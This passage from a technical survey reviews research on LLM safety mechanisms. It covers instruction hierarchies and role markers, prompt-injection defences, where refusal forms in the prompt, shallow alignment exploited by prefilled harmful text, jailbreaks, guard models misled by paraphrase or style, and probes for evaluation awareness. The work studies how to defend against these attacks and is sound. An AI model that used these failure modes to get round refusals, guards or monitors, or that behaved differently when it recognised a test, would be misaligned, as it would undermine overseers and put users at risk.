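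Behaviour depends on the markers more than this result suggests. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied how each instruction was delivered without changing its wording. They put the operator's instruction in either a real system message or a user message, and labelled it as the operator's policy in both cases. When this instruction came after the competing one, the two gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of the conflicts they resolved if it was in a developer message (gpt-oss's channel for operator instructions), and in 54% to 63% if it was in a user message. The text and order were the same, so the difference comes from the role.

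Not every model gives priority to instructions at the start of the prompt. The table shows how often each model followed the operator's instruction when it came first, in a real system or developer message, and a conflicting instruction came later. It excludes replies that followed neither.

| Model family | Operator's instruction wins |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% |

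In Qwen 3, moving the operator's instruction to the end raised its share by 20 to 48 points, the opposite of what the start-of-text shortcut would produce. Message boundaries matter too. Every model followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The start-of-text shortcut is therefore probably a product of Wang and colleagues' training data rather than a general property of chat models.

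A real system message could even be a disadvantage. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction at the start took precedence less often in a real system message than as labelled text in a user message. This was true of all 14 models. But the templates also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the text around the instruction differed between the two versions. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

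These conflicts can't show whether a model misjudged an instruction's source or recognised it and followed the other instruction anyway. Wang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using tasks in which user text is never an instruction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, although its activations contained a readable signal of how it would resolve them.

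Edelman and colleagues tested recognition directly by asking models whether a given snippet came from a tool. The markers are enough to answer correctly, because ordinary text can't contain a real special token. A model can find the last special token and read the role name after it, which two layers of attention can do. The models didn't reliably do this. Imitated markers misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but content hardly ever did, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content. When tool output imitated both the markers and the style of a user's message, most of the models tested carried out the false request more than 95% of the time. Relying on markers is therefore safer than relying on position only if the model can tell real markers from imitations.

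### Marking every token with its role

Wang and colleagues' gap gives every token a sign of its role, but putting the role into the token's vector is more direct. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE, 2024) learns one vector per role and adds it to every token with that role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates each data token's vector by a fixed 90 degrees in each pair of dimensions. A head that selects by such a sign is content-keyed in the sense used earlier, because the sign moves with the token.

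Zverev and colleagues compared rotation and ISE with ordinary models that had special tokens around instructions and data, plus a prompt explaining which was which. They trained all the models on the same harmless examples. Their main score is high if a model follows an extra request placed among the instructions but ignores it when it appears in the data. Rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 points across six models, while ISE gave no consistent gain. The ranking is not settled, since *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that ISE does better than rotation against direct prompt injection on Qwen3.

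Both methods have a drawback that tests of attack success don't measure. A model can resist an instruction in a document by treating it as data, which is what role separation requires, or by leaving it out. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which these two responses produce different outputs. When translating a document, for example, the model should translate an embedded question rather than omit it.

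| Llama 3.1 8B | Carried out the embedded request | Left it out |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49% | 8% |
| ISE | 14% | 20% |
| Rotation | 6% | 25% |

Both defences prevented most of the unwanted actions but made the model drop more text that it should have kept. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their position gap has this side effect.

Signs on every token also help only if the software assigns them correctly. An email program can identify text by its source, so it can mark an email's text as data whatever it contains. By contrast, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines ISE with new special tokens for five levels of authority and uses those tokens to determine each token's level. Edelman and colleagues point out that neither the studies of role vectors nor the study of the position gap tested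 inputs with imitated markers.

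## Where in the prompt does a model decide to refuse?

A chat assistant that refuses a harmful request usually does so in its first few words, so much of the computation behind the refusal has to happen while the model processes the prompt. Because of the causal mask, the last token of the request is the first that can carry information about the whole request. Only the few tokens of the template region follow it, and they are the same in every conversation. Researchers have found signals related to refusal both at the last token of the request and in the template region.

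### Attention moves to the template region

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, propose that models rely too heavily on the template region when they refuse, and call this template-anchored safety alignment. They studied six open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: two Gemma-2 models, two Llama-3 models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length, because a longer request could draw more attention simply by having more tokens.

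For each head, they added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to the user's request and, separately, to the template region, then compared the averages for harmful and harmless requests. With harmful requests, the heads that changed most tended to attend more to the template region and less to the request. One head in Llama-3-8B attended to "tea" in a harmless request, but to "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

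The size of the shift varies between models. In Llama-3-8B, attention to the request fell by 5 percentage points on average, and attention to the template region rose by 4.5. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the request fell by about 18 points, but attention to the template region rose by only 2.5, while attention to the first token of the prompt rose by 15. Leong and colleagues suggest that the heads attending to the first token are idle, which would mean that the main change in Llama-2 is less attention to the request, with little of it moving to the template.

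### Measuring the effect on refusal

Leong and colleagues used activation patching to test whether refusal depends on the template region. They first built a quick measure of whether a model is about to comply. They averaged the final-layer vector at the last token over harmless prompts and over harmful ones, then subtracted the harmful average from the harmless one. A prompt's compliance score, m, is the dot product of its own final-layer, last-token vector with this difference. The score separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98.7% accuracy on held-out data.

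They then ran a harmful prompt, but replaced the value vectors in one region with those from the matching harmless prompt. The normalised indirect effect is

(m(harmful, patched) − m(harmful)) / (m(harmless) − m(harmful))

This measure is 0 if the patch changes nothing, and 1 if the patched prompt scores as high as the harmless one. Leong and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and patched a growing number of them. Patching a few heads had a large effect in the template region but little effect in the request. In most models, a wide gap remained however many heads they patched.

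The template tokens are identical in both prompts, so any information about harm in their vectors must have come from the request in earlier layers. Patching the request changes what the last token reads from it directly, but leaves the information already copied into the template region. The experiment therefore shows the main route by which information about harm reaches the last token, not that the request matters less than the template.

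Feed-forward blocks also contribute to refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training, and found that refusal transferred mostly with the feed-forward weights and much less with the attention weights. The two results are compatible if attention carries information about the request to the template tokens and feed-forward blocks there turn it into a refusal.

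### Checking for harm during the reply

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around refusal. Leong and colleagues trained a probe for harm at each layer and template position in Llama-3-8B, then ran the probes on harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. When a jailbreak succeeded, the probes detected less harm throughout the template region. When it failed, the harm detected near the end of the region started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an undisguised harmful request.

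If refusal depends on a check in the template region, repeating the check during the reply could catch harm the first check missed. Leong and colleagues found that probes from the middle layers of the template region also detected harm in the first 50 tokens of replies. As a defence, they ran one of these probes on every token the model generated. Whenever the probe's score passed a threshold, they added the harm direction to the model's activations, which triggered a refusal. The table shows how often three kinds of jailbreak succeeded without and with the defence.

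| Jailbreak | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Generated suffixes | 62.3% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 3.1% |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 94.3% → 11.9% | 56.6% → 16.2% |

Leong and colleagues chose the probe's layer and position using replies to the second and third kinds of jailbreak, so those results may be somewhat optimistic, although the test requests were new. They also didn't report how often the defence interrupts harmless replies. They call the defence a proof of concept because it adds a check without changing what the model has learned.

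### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may instead be detecting whether the model will refuse, since models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that each model (Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2) accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for accepted harmless ones.

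| Type of request | Closer at the last token of the request | Closer at the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, activations group by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the template they group by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request, but only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harm in all the models.

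Zhao and colleagues object to their own interpretation that the model might misjudge the exceptions, in which case the signal at the end of the template could still be about harm. To test this, they extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1, so they are nearly unrelated. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse.

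To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence by itself, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. But for a harmful request, where the right answer is "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If this direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely. It seems to promote refusal words even when they mean that the request is safe.

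### How a model can register harm and still comply

If harm and refusal have separate signals, the model needs a further step to turn one into the other, and that step can fail. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also changed the harm signal very little. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* found that probes could detect harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the reply began, including prompts that the model went on to obey. That study covered seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

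Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the model's activations at the earlier position, so it doesn't rely on the later step that jailbreaks often disrupt. Using Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. This was one of its best results, but across all types of jailbreak it performed comparably to or better than Llama Guard 3. It can also identify harmless requests that the model is about to refuse by mistake.

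The detector can't help when a jailbreak hides the harm itself. *HARC* (Chua and Wu, 2026) found that some attacks suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harmfulness direction. It also found that models recognise harmful content while generating it, even if they missed the harm in the prompt. This is a reason to check the reply as well as the request.

Another remedy is to tie the two signals together. The fine-tuning method in *HARC* does this at positions in both the prompt and the reply, and it balanced safety and usefulness better than six other methods. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that models represent the judgement of a request's safety and the decision to answer along nearly unrelated directions, and they edit the model's weights to align the two directions.

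### Where in the reply a refusal can begin

The position of a refusal in the reply matters too. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fed the same harmful replies to safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. For both models, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

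Changing the first few words of a reply can make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because pretrained models have already learned how such sentences continue. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary requests just by making these openings more likely.

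A model would learn no more than this because the refusals in its training data almost always come at the beginning of the reply, which makes this a case of format-rigid training. People who write example replies don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. A model trained on its own replies rarely produces such examples either, once it has learned to refuse at the start. When a reply already contained five tokens of harmful text, the safety-trained Llama-2 went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%.

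Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests, together with ordinary harmless ones, and varied where the refusal began. Half the time the refusal came first, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful reply. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a slight loss in general usefulness.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested how far into a reply this kind of training still works. A Gemma-2-9B model trained this way refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, when the reply already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. The original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The trained model still refused less often as the harmful text grew longer. Varying the positions had a similarly limited effect in Yudin's addition models. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time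 after 100 tokens of harmful text.

A longer harmful beginning changes both the position where a refusal would start and the text before it, and language models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so these results don't show that the models count tokens to decide whether to refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about this tendency, the safety-training signal is concentrated on the early tokens and leaves later predictions almost unchanged. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to weak training signals at later positions. To isolate the effect of position, a researcher could compare harmful beginnings with harmless ones of the same length.

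Diffusion language models help to separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of when it is generated. They fill in the tokens of a reply over several steps, so a token near the end can be generated before one near the beginning. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that tokens fixed in the earliest steps had the strongest influence on safety, and that this influence declined as tokens were fixed later. Ordinary models generate tokens from left to right, so some of what looks like an effect of position in these models may be an effect of generation order.

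More recent training methods can extend or move the effect of safety training:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, it suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.
- *ShallowDefend* (2026), from October 2026, still describes current safety training as shallow. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request before deciding. The effect of training was then spread over the assessment and peaked around the token that states the decision.
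- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) moves the decision in the other direction. It trains models that reason in writing to make the safety decision before the reasoning begins.

The place where a model decides to refuse therefore depends at least partly on the format of its safety training.

### Repairing refusal in one template

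Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and developers have methods for restoring them. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restored refusals survive a change of chat template. In the paper's scenario, an attacker mixes harmful examples into data for a useful skill, such as writing database queries. A developer trains a model on the data, discovers the problem and repairs the model without knowing which template the attacker used.

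Guo and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of 700 harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after an attack in its native chat template raised the rate to 62.1%. SSRD is an existing defence that corrects the model's internal activations, and ROPD is the defence Guo and colleagues propose. The original model needed no repair, so its figures depend only on the test template.

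| Version of the model | Repaired and tested in native template | Repaired in native, tested in minimal template | Repaired and tested in minimal template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the attack | 1.7% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Repaired with SSRD | 3.1% | 22.3% | 46.3% |
| Repaired with ROPD | 2.4% | 19.7% | 28.3% |

Much of SSRD's rise from 3.1% to 46.3% comes from weak refusal in the minimal template, and less than half can be due to the mismatch with the attack. Guo and colleagues use the rise as evidence that defences depend on matching templates, but the two figures differ in both the repair template and the test template. Changing only the test template raises the rate to 22.3%, and the original model already had a rate of 18.6% with that test template. When the attack, repair and test all used the minimal template, SSRD still left a rate of 28.4%.

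Another of their experiments shows the effect of template mismatch more clearly. They repaired the model with ROPD and always tested it in the native template, where the attack had taken place. With 1,500 examples, repairing it in the native template reduced the attack success rate to 2.4%, but repairing it in the minimal template left the rate at 35.6%. With 6,500 examples, the rates were 1.8% and 26.0%. Adding examples in the minimal template helped, but far less than switching to the native one.

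ROPD trains the repaired model to imitate the original model on harmful requests and the attacked model on the useful task. It was less sensitive to the template than most of the other defences, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't eliminate this sensitivity. They conclude that testing a repaired model in only one template overstates its safety.

Models that nobody had attacked also varied between templates. The third column below is for a template that the researchers wrote for the attacker.

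| Original model | Native template | Minimal template | Attacker's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 6.7% | 49.9% |

Llama-2 was slightly safer in the attacker's template than in its own, so an unfamiliar template doesn't always weaken refusal. The template clearly matters, but changing it alters the wording, the markers and the distances at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these affects refusal.

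### Is refusal keyed to the template's tokens or to their place?

The template region always has the same tokens in the same place, so the results of Leong and colleagues could come from either a mechanism that looks for the token "assistant" or one that reads from a fixed distance back. The model may also use neither method to select these tokens. They are the only tokens between the request and the reply, so information about the whole request may collect there because the model has nowhere else to process it.

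It is also unclear why the harm signal appears at the last token of the request. That token differs from one request to the next, so the signal can't depend on one particular word. The model also can't identify the token by the template that follows it, because the causal mask hides later tokens. The signal may form there because the request is complete, or because many requests end in punctuation. In a case study of only one pair of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, Leong and colleagues found that a quotation mark at the end of a request affected refusal in much the same way as the template tokens. This suggests that a token doesn't have to belong to the template to play this role.

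The best evidence that the template tokens themselves matter comes from Zhang and colleagues. While a model was writing a harmful reply, they inserted another copy of the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. In Gemma-2-9B, inserting them after 500 tokens of harmful text raised the refusal rate from almost zero to between 79% and 94%, depending on the test set. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time under the same conditions. The tokens can therefore trigger refusal far from their usual place at the end of the prompt.

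In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues also compared different tokens inserted in the same place. A probe could detect harm much better at "assistant", or at one of the template's special tokens, than at a line break. This favours a mechanism keyed to the markers' content, but it doesn't rule out position, because the inserted tokens still came directly before the generated text, at their usual distance from it. The comparison with the line break also measured how well a probe could detect harm, not how often the model refused.

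Zhang and colleagues' study is also valuable because it includes newer models, such as gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Leong, Zhao, Guo and their colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues could observe only Claude's replies, so the result doesn't show where Claude's refusal signal forms.

A decisive experiment would have to vary the marker tokens and their position separately, using layouts the model already knows. Researchers could train a model on harmless conversations in many layouts, with different markers and varying amounts of neutral text between the markers and the reply. They would then teach it to refuse in only one layout and test harmful requests in the others. If refusal carried over to layouts with the same markers at a new distance from the reply, but not to layouts with new markers at the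 old distance, it would be keyed to the markers. The opposite result would show that it is keyed to position. If refusal carried over to every layout, it would depend on neither. Activation patching could then show whether the refusal signal had moved with the markers or stayed next to the reply.

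## Do safety classifiers and probes respond to meaning or to surface form?

Besides relying on a chat model's own refusals, many developers run a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Some also use probes, which look for warning signs in the chat model's activations. Guard models and probes both learn from labelled examples. If the harmful examples share a phrasing or layout that the harmless ones lack, either kind of classifier can learn to detect that phrasing or layout instead of the harm.

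### Paraphrases that change the verdict

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech detection dataset, and on paraphrases of those replies. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the replies, paraphrased each one in several ways, and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. The guard models gave each version a probability of being safe, with 0.5 as the threshold.

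The label flip rate is the share of original replies with at least one paraphrase that gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for replies that the guard first scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 and above).

| Guard model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
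| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

The first and last columns probably describe groups of very different sizes. The confidently unsafe rates match simple fractions (1/2, 3/4, 3/5, 5/14, 7/18 and 17/32), which suggests at most a few dozen replies per model, whereas a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500. If Granite Guardian 2B flipped on 5 of 14 replies, its true rate could be from about 16% to 61%. The difference between unsafe and safe replies is too large for small samples to explain, but they could explain the ranking of the models.

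A reply counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so a flip rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all paraphrases do. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the verdict, 65% of the original replies would count as flipped. Part of the contrast may also be regression to the mean. Most replies in this test scored as safe, so a very low score is unusual and may partly reflect an unlucky choice of words. If so, a paraphrase will tend to score closer to the average.

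Some of the paraphrases may have changed the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Keeping only its most confident decisions raised this to 92%, but the judge then accepted just 7% of the similar pairs. The share of correct acceptances was probably higher for the paraphrases, since only a quarter of the test pairs were that similar. If three quarters of the candidate paraphrases had kept their meaning, the error rates that gave 64% on the test pairs would make 94% of the accepted paraphrases genuine.

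Even so, in one published example, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so a guard may be right to score the two differently.

Paraphrases that people wrote and checked are better evidence. On one such set of refusals, the 8B Llama Guard gave every wording an average score of at least 0.96. After certain user prompts, however, a paraphrase's score differed from the original refusal's by as much as 0.99. So wording can change the verdict on a plain refusal, though it rarely did in this set.

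### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also propose a training method that needs no human labels. It uses the guard's own scores to compute one target score for each set of paraphrases, then trains the guard to reduce the average distance between the individual scores and that target.

The choice of training target matters. Suppose five paraphrases get safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Training the guard on their mean, 0.54, would teach it to call all five safe. The median is lower, at 0.40. Pinneri and Louizos recommend converting the scores to log-odds and checking whether they have a longer tail on one side. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.25. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if there is no clear tail, it is the 40th.

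This training reduced the flip rate, averaged over the three groups, from 28–51% to 7–25%. That average gives the small unsafe group the same weight as the large safe one. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, rose in five of the six models and fell by 0.1 points in the other, for an average gain of 1.6 points.

Flip rate must be read alongside accuracy, because a guard that calls everything safe never flips. Training towards the mean moved some models in this direction. They flipped less on ambiguous replies, but they no longer rated any reply confidently unsafe, and their accuracy fell. Even with the recommended target, the smaller ShieldGemma's average flip rate dropped from 35% to 7%, while its accuracy rose only from 48% to 49%.

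The method also made some results worse. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips among replies confidently classified as unsafe fell in all six models, but flips among those confidently classified as safe rose in three. In the larger Granite Guardian, they rose from 19% to 27%. The effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was also mixed. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.18 in the larger Llama Guard but rose from 0.09 to 0.13 in the larger Granite Guardian.

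### Why two of the four cells are not enough

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety scores overstate how safely they will behave in use. Researchers have trained probes to detect this recognition by separating benchmark prompts from ordinary user prompts. But benchmark prompts usually have a rigid format, such as a multiple-choice question, while users write freely, so the probe may detect the format rather than evaluation awareness.

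Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual). The usual training data covers only two of the four combinations, benchmark-style evaluation and casual deployment. Let c be +1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment, and let f be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for casual format. Suppose the probe's score is

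a × c + b × f

where a positive score means "evaluation". The two usual combinations score a + b and −(a + b), so training can make the sum large without determining how much of it comes from context. The three-token head had the same problem with its position and content bonuses. The other two combinations depend on the difference between a and b, and if b is larger, the probe gets both wrong.

Devbunova tested this on activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two columns show the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation. The standard probe was trained on only the first two rows, and the paired probe on all four.

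| Prompts | Score | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format (three well-known benchmarks) | a + b | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Deployment, casual format (user prompts from ShareGPT) | −(a + b) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format (ShareGPT prompts, rewritten) | b − a | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Evaluation, casual format (openings of MuTual dialogues) | a − b | 0.0% | 100.0% |

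The standard probe failed as the formula predicts when b exceeds a. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Tone doesn't explain it either. When a language model rewrote the user prompts in academic prose but left them in free form, the probe still classified almost none as evaluation. The results were similar in all the layers for which Devbunova gives figures.

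This failure shows that format influenced the probe more than context did, but not that the model lacks information about context. Devbunova offers the paired probe as evidence that the model has this information. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) agree in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, describing Devbunova's paired training as recovering a genuine context signal.

The paired probe could also succeed by recognising typical ShareGPT topics, because the evaluation and deployment prompts still come from different datasets. All the deployment prompts began as ShareGPT conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The probe's test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, so this shortcut would work on both. This explanation is more plausible because the probe classified all the casual evaluation prompts as evaluation, even though each is only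 the first turn of a dialogue and contains little to identify it as a test. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as deployment. A stronger experiment would train a probe on all four combinations and then test it on new datasets for each.

### Does a context signal survive other controls?

Nayan and colleagues also asked models whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a random deployment prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of 37 open models reached 0.71 on ordinary transcripts, compared with 0.82 for people. On Devbunova's four-way data, the best reached 0.62. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.64 to 0.49 because it correctly labelled more than 90% of the benchmark-style evaluation prompts but also labelled almost all the benchmark-style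 deployment prompts as evaluation.

Probes did somewhat better than direct questions. In ten Gemma models, probes trained on other prompts scored 0.63 to 0.75 on the four-way data. These scores are for the best layer in each model, chosen after the results were known. The averages over layers were only 0.46 to 0.60.

On a separate set of questions, about whether a model is under its developers' oversight, adding the same text before or after every question reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 58% to 34%. A probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewrites damage the model's answer but leave its internal representation intact. However, the wording of the questions themselves didn't change, so a probe that relied on that wording would also have kept working.

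They also found that adding an evaluation-versus-deployment direction to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, up or down depending on the sign. Random directions had no such effect. This suggests that the direction affects the model's behaviour, whether it represents context, format or some of each.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for format differently, by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. This rules out the multiple-choice layout as an explanation. The probe could still respond to words such as "benchmark", which is a narrower ability than recognising a test when the prompt contains no such words.

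### Probes for harmful prompts

Data for harmful-prompt probes often has the same gap. A typical training set combines ordinary instructions from one dataset with harmful requests from another, so the label correlates with each dataset's topics and phrasing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) warns that datasets containing only harmful or only harmless prompts make shortcut learning trivial.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. On two new datasets of harmful prompts, they recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts and classified the rest as harmless. On a new dataset of harmless prompts, they were right 79% to 95% of the time.

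To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues created harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content but kept the grammar and length, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. It then paraphrased these harmless prompts. The table shows accuracy for AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Model | Original harmful prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and reworded prompts |
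|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the cleaned prompts as harmful but classified most of them as harmless after rewording, so phrasing clearly affected their output. But a probe that labeled every reworded prompt harmless would also do well in the last column. Rewording the harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probes still flag them.

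The probes also responded to vocabulary. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The keyword filter described at the start makes the same error, although the probes read the model's activations.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves to classify ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects the model's judgement of harm. The same applies to the template-region probes discussed above unless researchers test them on new kinds of prompts.

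Accuracy near zero can also make a probe look worse than it is. If every score on a new dataset falls slightly, harmful prompts can all drop below a fixed cut-off while still scoring higher than harmless ones. AUC avoids this because it uses no cut-off. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used AUC to test probes on datasets left out of training, with 13 benchmarks in all. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on HarmBench's harmful prompts was 0.81, well above guessing. David and Fomin also trained on more varied data than Wang and colleagues did, so the difference in results doesn't come from the measure alone.

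David and Fomin then improved the probes by adding a short instruction after the user's message and reading the activations at its last token. Asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen. Asking it to use the meaningless labels A and B raised the AUC by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Adding off-topic text changed the AUC by at most 0.14 points in Llama and Qwen and raised it by 1.3 in Gemma.

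The off-topic text controls for position, because it also moves the reading point to a fixed token after the request. In Llama this alone didn't help, so the benefit came from asking for a classification. The success of the labels A and B shows that naming the harm adds little to the ranking. It doesn't show that the probe ignores meaning, since the probe still learned from harmful and harmless examples. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself. They cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUC dropped by 8 to 16 points on unfamiliar datasets. The dataset-specific features that Fomin examined inside the models did not cause the drop, so shortcuts of that kind may be only part of the problem.

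### Safety judges and writing style

Guard models also score replies in safety benchmarks. If a guard model reacts to style, it can make one chat model look safer than another merely because the two write differently.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news or stories. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases. The table compares the original replies with the stories.

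| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Style can shift a judge's verdicts in either direction. Three judges were more lenient overall with stories, missing more harm but also raising fewer false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. The numbers are small, and the largest increase in missed replies, 24 percentage points, is 12 of 50.

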